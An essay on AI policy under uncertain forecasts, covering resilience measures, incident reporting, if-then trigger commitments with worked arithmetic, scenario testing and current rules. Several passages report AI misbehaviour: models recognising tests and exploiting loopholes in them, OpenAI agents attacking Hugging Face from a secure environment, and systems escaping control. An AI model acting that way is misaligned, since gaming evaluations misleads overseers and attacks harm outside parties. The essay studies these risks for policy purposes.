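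They sort resilience measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds the knowledge that defenders need, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third covers direct defences, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They call the measures in these three groups "no regret" policies because such measures help whatever happens with AI. They don't apply the term to the fourth group, which includes several competing regulators and open models. They admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control.

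Biological weapons show why resilience can appeal to people with very different forecasts. An attacker who gets instructions from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biological material and track dangerous substances. These measures also protect people from attackers who never use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case about hacking. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders adopted these tools and mostly benefited more than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition to internet-connected computers was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

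"No regret" is too strong if it means that a policy has no cost. In the invented example, building defences has a regret of 2 if progress stalls, because the money could have gone elsewhere. Officials also need a forecast to decide how much to spend and how quickly. If a hospital needs two years to replace its computer systems, someone has to forecast what AI will enable hackers to do in two years, although this is much easier than forecasting when AGI will arrive.

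It is less clear that resilience would protect people from an AI system that escapes control. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that many defences against misuse would also work against a misaligned system. For instance, a bank's checks on large transfers apply whether a human or a machine requests the money. This argument is plausible for systems not much more capable than the people who designed the checks. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about whether it holds for far more capable systems.

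Governments have also been slow to build resilience, even though so many people can support it. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. They observed in May 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate supported, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

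*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should concentrate on their own ability to respond. It proposes that they collect information, hire experts and acquire adjustable legal powers now, but avoid heavy regulation until the need for it is clear. It supports this with examples of laws that failed to anticipate technology, such as a 1992 US law regulating home taping. Personal computers made most of that law obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

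Winter and Bullock accept that their plan requires some prediction. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that governments need years to prepare. They say most of their measures will be redundant if progress levels off.

The "radical" part depends on a bolder prediction than the rest. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on these preparations, because even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over. To support a modest team of model testers, an official only has to believe that AI will remain important. To support nearly unlimited spending, she has to believe that the stakes are enormous, that the money would improve the outcome, and that it would do less good elsewhere. People who doubt long-term forecasts have no reason to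 accept all three claims.

### Paying for better evidence

Officials often have to choose policies before they have good evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts helped to produce the report. According to it, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Since the report doesn't identify one of these paths as the expert view, officials can't resolve the dilemma by adopting such a view.

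Governments can adopt rules that produce evidence about AI's dangers without assuming that a catastrophe is coming. Companies know far more than governments about what their models can do and how people use them. A government can require companies to test models before release and disclose the results, and collect reports of harm afterwards. It can also protect outside researchers who try in good faith to break a model's safeguards, which many companies' terms of service appear to forbid. A skeptic who thinks the danger is exaggerated should want this evidence too, since it might support her view.

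In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for a registry, model evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, and set out milestones for better understanding AI's risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) welcomes the milestones but warns that people could misuse similar arguments to prevent action. It argues that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can make the evidence harder to get. Tobacco companies benefited from such a standard when they used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. The warning applies most strongly to disclosure rules, because demanding proof of a danger first could keep companies from having to release the information that might prove it.

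Information is useful only if it is accurate and arrives in time to affect a decision. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. An official who relies on such tests is implicitly predicting that they will remain informative as models improve.

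Reporting rules can also miss important events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European duty to report incidents has important limits, and that regulators must interpret it in light of its purpose to ensure similar incidents are reported. It also suggests that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. If the rules miss the most worrying incidents, a low number of reports could make AI look safer than it is.

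Governments have begun to ask for time to test new models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted to assess its capabilities. The public got the model on 9 July 2026. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, by the same writers, reports that the White House later announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but chose not to publish it. There may be good security reasons for keeping parts of the framework secret, but a secret test does little to settle a public dispute, because outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

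Gathering evidence first also works only if the decision can wait. Two years of incident reports will help an official who has to decide in 2029, but not one who has to decide next spring.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise to act if a stated condition is met. Holden Karnofsky argued for such commitments on AI in 2024. A company might promise, for example, that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that reliably prevent this. The idea had spread widely among developers by 2025, when Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing risks as their models become more capable.

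People who disagree about when AI models will become dangerous can support the same commitment to act if a test shows that one has. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year thinks the commitment will soon matter, while someone who expects none before 2060 thinks it will require almost nothing until then. But the second person still has to trust the test. If a model can pass an examination about biological weapons without being much help to a real attacker, the commitment may take effect when there is no danger.

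The more serious weakness is that the trigger may fire too late. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. If the length of task that AI can do keeps doubling at a steady rate, the trigger has to be no higher than

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

The trigger should be at about 27 hours if the doubling time is METR's historical 210 days, and at about 10 hours if it is the 135 days of 2025. If the company tests only every six months, a model could pass the trigger almost six months before anyone notices, so the trigger has to drop to about 15 hours in the first case and 4 hours in the second.

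Whoever writes the commitment therefore needs to forecast the pace of progress, and the choice of forecast matters in practice. In early 2026 the best model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, which would have set off the 10-hour trigger but not the 27-hour one. The forecast only has to cover the time needed to build the safeguard, so it is easier to make than one for 2040. But someone also has to judge where the danger begins, which nobody has measured.

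A late trigger would also make the adaptive policy worse in the invented example. If the restrictions came too late to do much good, the policy's loss under rapid progress might be 72 instead of 45. Its largest regret would then be 32, slightly more than the largest regret from restricting AI immediately. An official would have reason to prefer immediate restrictions if she put the chance of rapid progress above about 40%, rather than 81%.

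One way to avoid acting too late is to act on expected progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

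This kind of trigger can fire in time, but it loses part of the appeal of if-then commitments. People who distrust forecasts could accept a commitment that depended on an observed fact, but now they have to trust a company's expectations. Anthropic probably has better information about its future models than anyone else, but outsiders can't check most of it. A company might also expect less progress when expecting more would trigger expensive obligations. An outside body that could see the evidence and decide whether the threshold had been met would reduce this problem, though it would have to make a forecast too.

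Even so, such a forecast differs from a prediction about the 2040s, because Anthropic is extending a trend that it measures itself and will find out fairly soon whether it was right. Forecasting too high is also less harmful than forecasting too low, because it leads the company to introduce some safeguards before it needs them, whereas a low forecast could leave it without them when they matter.

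### Testing a policy against a story

The AI Futures Project asks people who propose an AI policy to put it through "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how events might unfold if governments adopted it and looking for the point where the policy fails. They don't have to say how likely the scenario is. Someone who makes the simple-sounding demand that companies pause at a certain level of capability, for example, has to say who measures the capability, who gives the order, and what happens when a company refuses.

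In a discussion with readers, the project suggested checking whether a plan works only if a major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives suggest. The project counts this against a plan but doesn't rule the plan out, since the planner may have a good argument that the actor will behave that way. One reader objected that national leaders often act from pride or on a whim, so a plan that suits everyone's interests can still fail. Another pointed out that a scenario depends on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will obey. Both objections are good reasons to write several scenarios with different leaders and failures. They also apply to the project's own *AI 2040*, which depends on the American and Chinese governments keeping a deal for more than a decade.

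A few stories can't cover many possibilities, and Lempert and colleagues warn that any small set is bound to be wrong. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to be more systematic. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions about advanced AI, such as whether AI speeds up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, agree to binding limits. From the 512 combinations of answers, they discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types.

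They relied on predictions again when they discarded combinations. For example, they considered it unrealistic that the United States and China would enter an all-out AI race before AI had accelerated research that much. Ruling this out removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments might well race because they expect AI to accelerate research later, as Fisher and Severini would predict. A policy that worked in all the remaining scenarios would not have been tested against such a race.

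The researchers acknowledge that people will judge plausibility differently, and they asked outside experts to look for blind spots. Officials could go further by asking someone who disagrees with them to choose a few of the scenarios. If a policy fails in one of them, they can argue about whether to change it before arguing about how likely the scenario is.

### How far current rules depend on the long term

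To see how much a measure depends on a long-term prediction, one can imagine learning for certain that nobody will build AGI before 2070, and ask whether the measure would still be worth keeping. Here is a rough classification on that basis:

| Instrument | What it asks for | Dependence on a long-term prediction |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models publish their safety policies, and some of their staff get whistleblower protection | Low |
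| White House accord | Six companies set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Low |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers write detailed safety frameworks and reports on their models, some of which go to a regulator | Low to moderate |
| Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress | The company judges whether AI is speeding up progress, or soon will | Low, but it depends heavily on a forecast for the near future |

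SB 53 could easily be justified without agreement about the long term. As Winter and Bullock explain, it and similar state laws mostly require companies to publish the kind of document they were already publishing voluntarily. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. Supporting the law requires believing that such risks are possible, but not that they will arrive by any particular date.

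The European code calls for considerably more information, so it needs a somewhat stronger justification. Present dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking, may provide one. But the more work the code creates, the more its justification depends on how dangerous future models will be. The code invokes a version of the precautionary principle that weighs the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating, which requires estimating what would happen in each case.

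President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord's name is not a bold prediction. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by 31 December. Auditors would be useful even if AI stopped improving. It is too early to say how demanding the audits will be, since the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline.

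The AI Futures Project's call to hold back superintelligence until 2040, by contrast, depends heavily on a long-term forecast. If nobody could build superintelligence before 2070, it would make no sense to reorganise an entire industry to delay it.

Laws can also contain predictions in their definitions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. This assumed that the models worth regulating would stay expensive. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a leading model, apparently after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. They recommend letting a regulator update such definitions, which makes a bad prediction easier to correct but gives more power to unelected officials.

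### Too weak or not worth the cost

Some measures may be acceptable to everyone because they change very little. If transformative AI is only a few years away, publishing safety policies and hiring auditors may barely reduce the main danger. A disclosure rule can reveal that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't stop a company from doing anything, so someone still needs the legal power, expertise and will to act. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation will not be enough if transformative AI is imminent and severe risks are already appearing.

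In the invented example, building defences alone leads to a loss of 70 under rapid progress, compared with 40 for restricting AI now. If the official has no reliable warning sign, these may be her only serious options. If stalled and gradual progress are equally likely, restricting AI now is the better of the two when the chance of rapid progress exceeds about 43%. An official who thinks the chance is 60% therefore shouldn't settle for defences alone just because all her colleagues support them.

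The measures also have drawbacks if transformative AI is far away. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Their description leaves out the work of gathering the information and keeping it secure. Audits are more expensive, and they can create false confidence if the auditors mainly check that the paperwork is in order. These drawbacks are small compared with those of a ban, but a skeptic can reasonably ask how the public benefits.

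Supporters of these policies can answer skeptics of long-term forecasting more easily than they can answer people who expect rapid progress. They can choose measures that also help with present problems, put an expiry date on the rest, and drop any that produce nothing useful. But these steps don't make a weak measure stronger if AI advances quickly. Governments would then need powers they can use at short notice, and people would have to agree in advance on when to use them. Reaching that agreement brings back the dispute about how fast AI will progress, but the dispute is narrower because officials have to forecast only as far ahead as it takes to build their safeguards.
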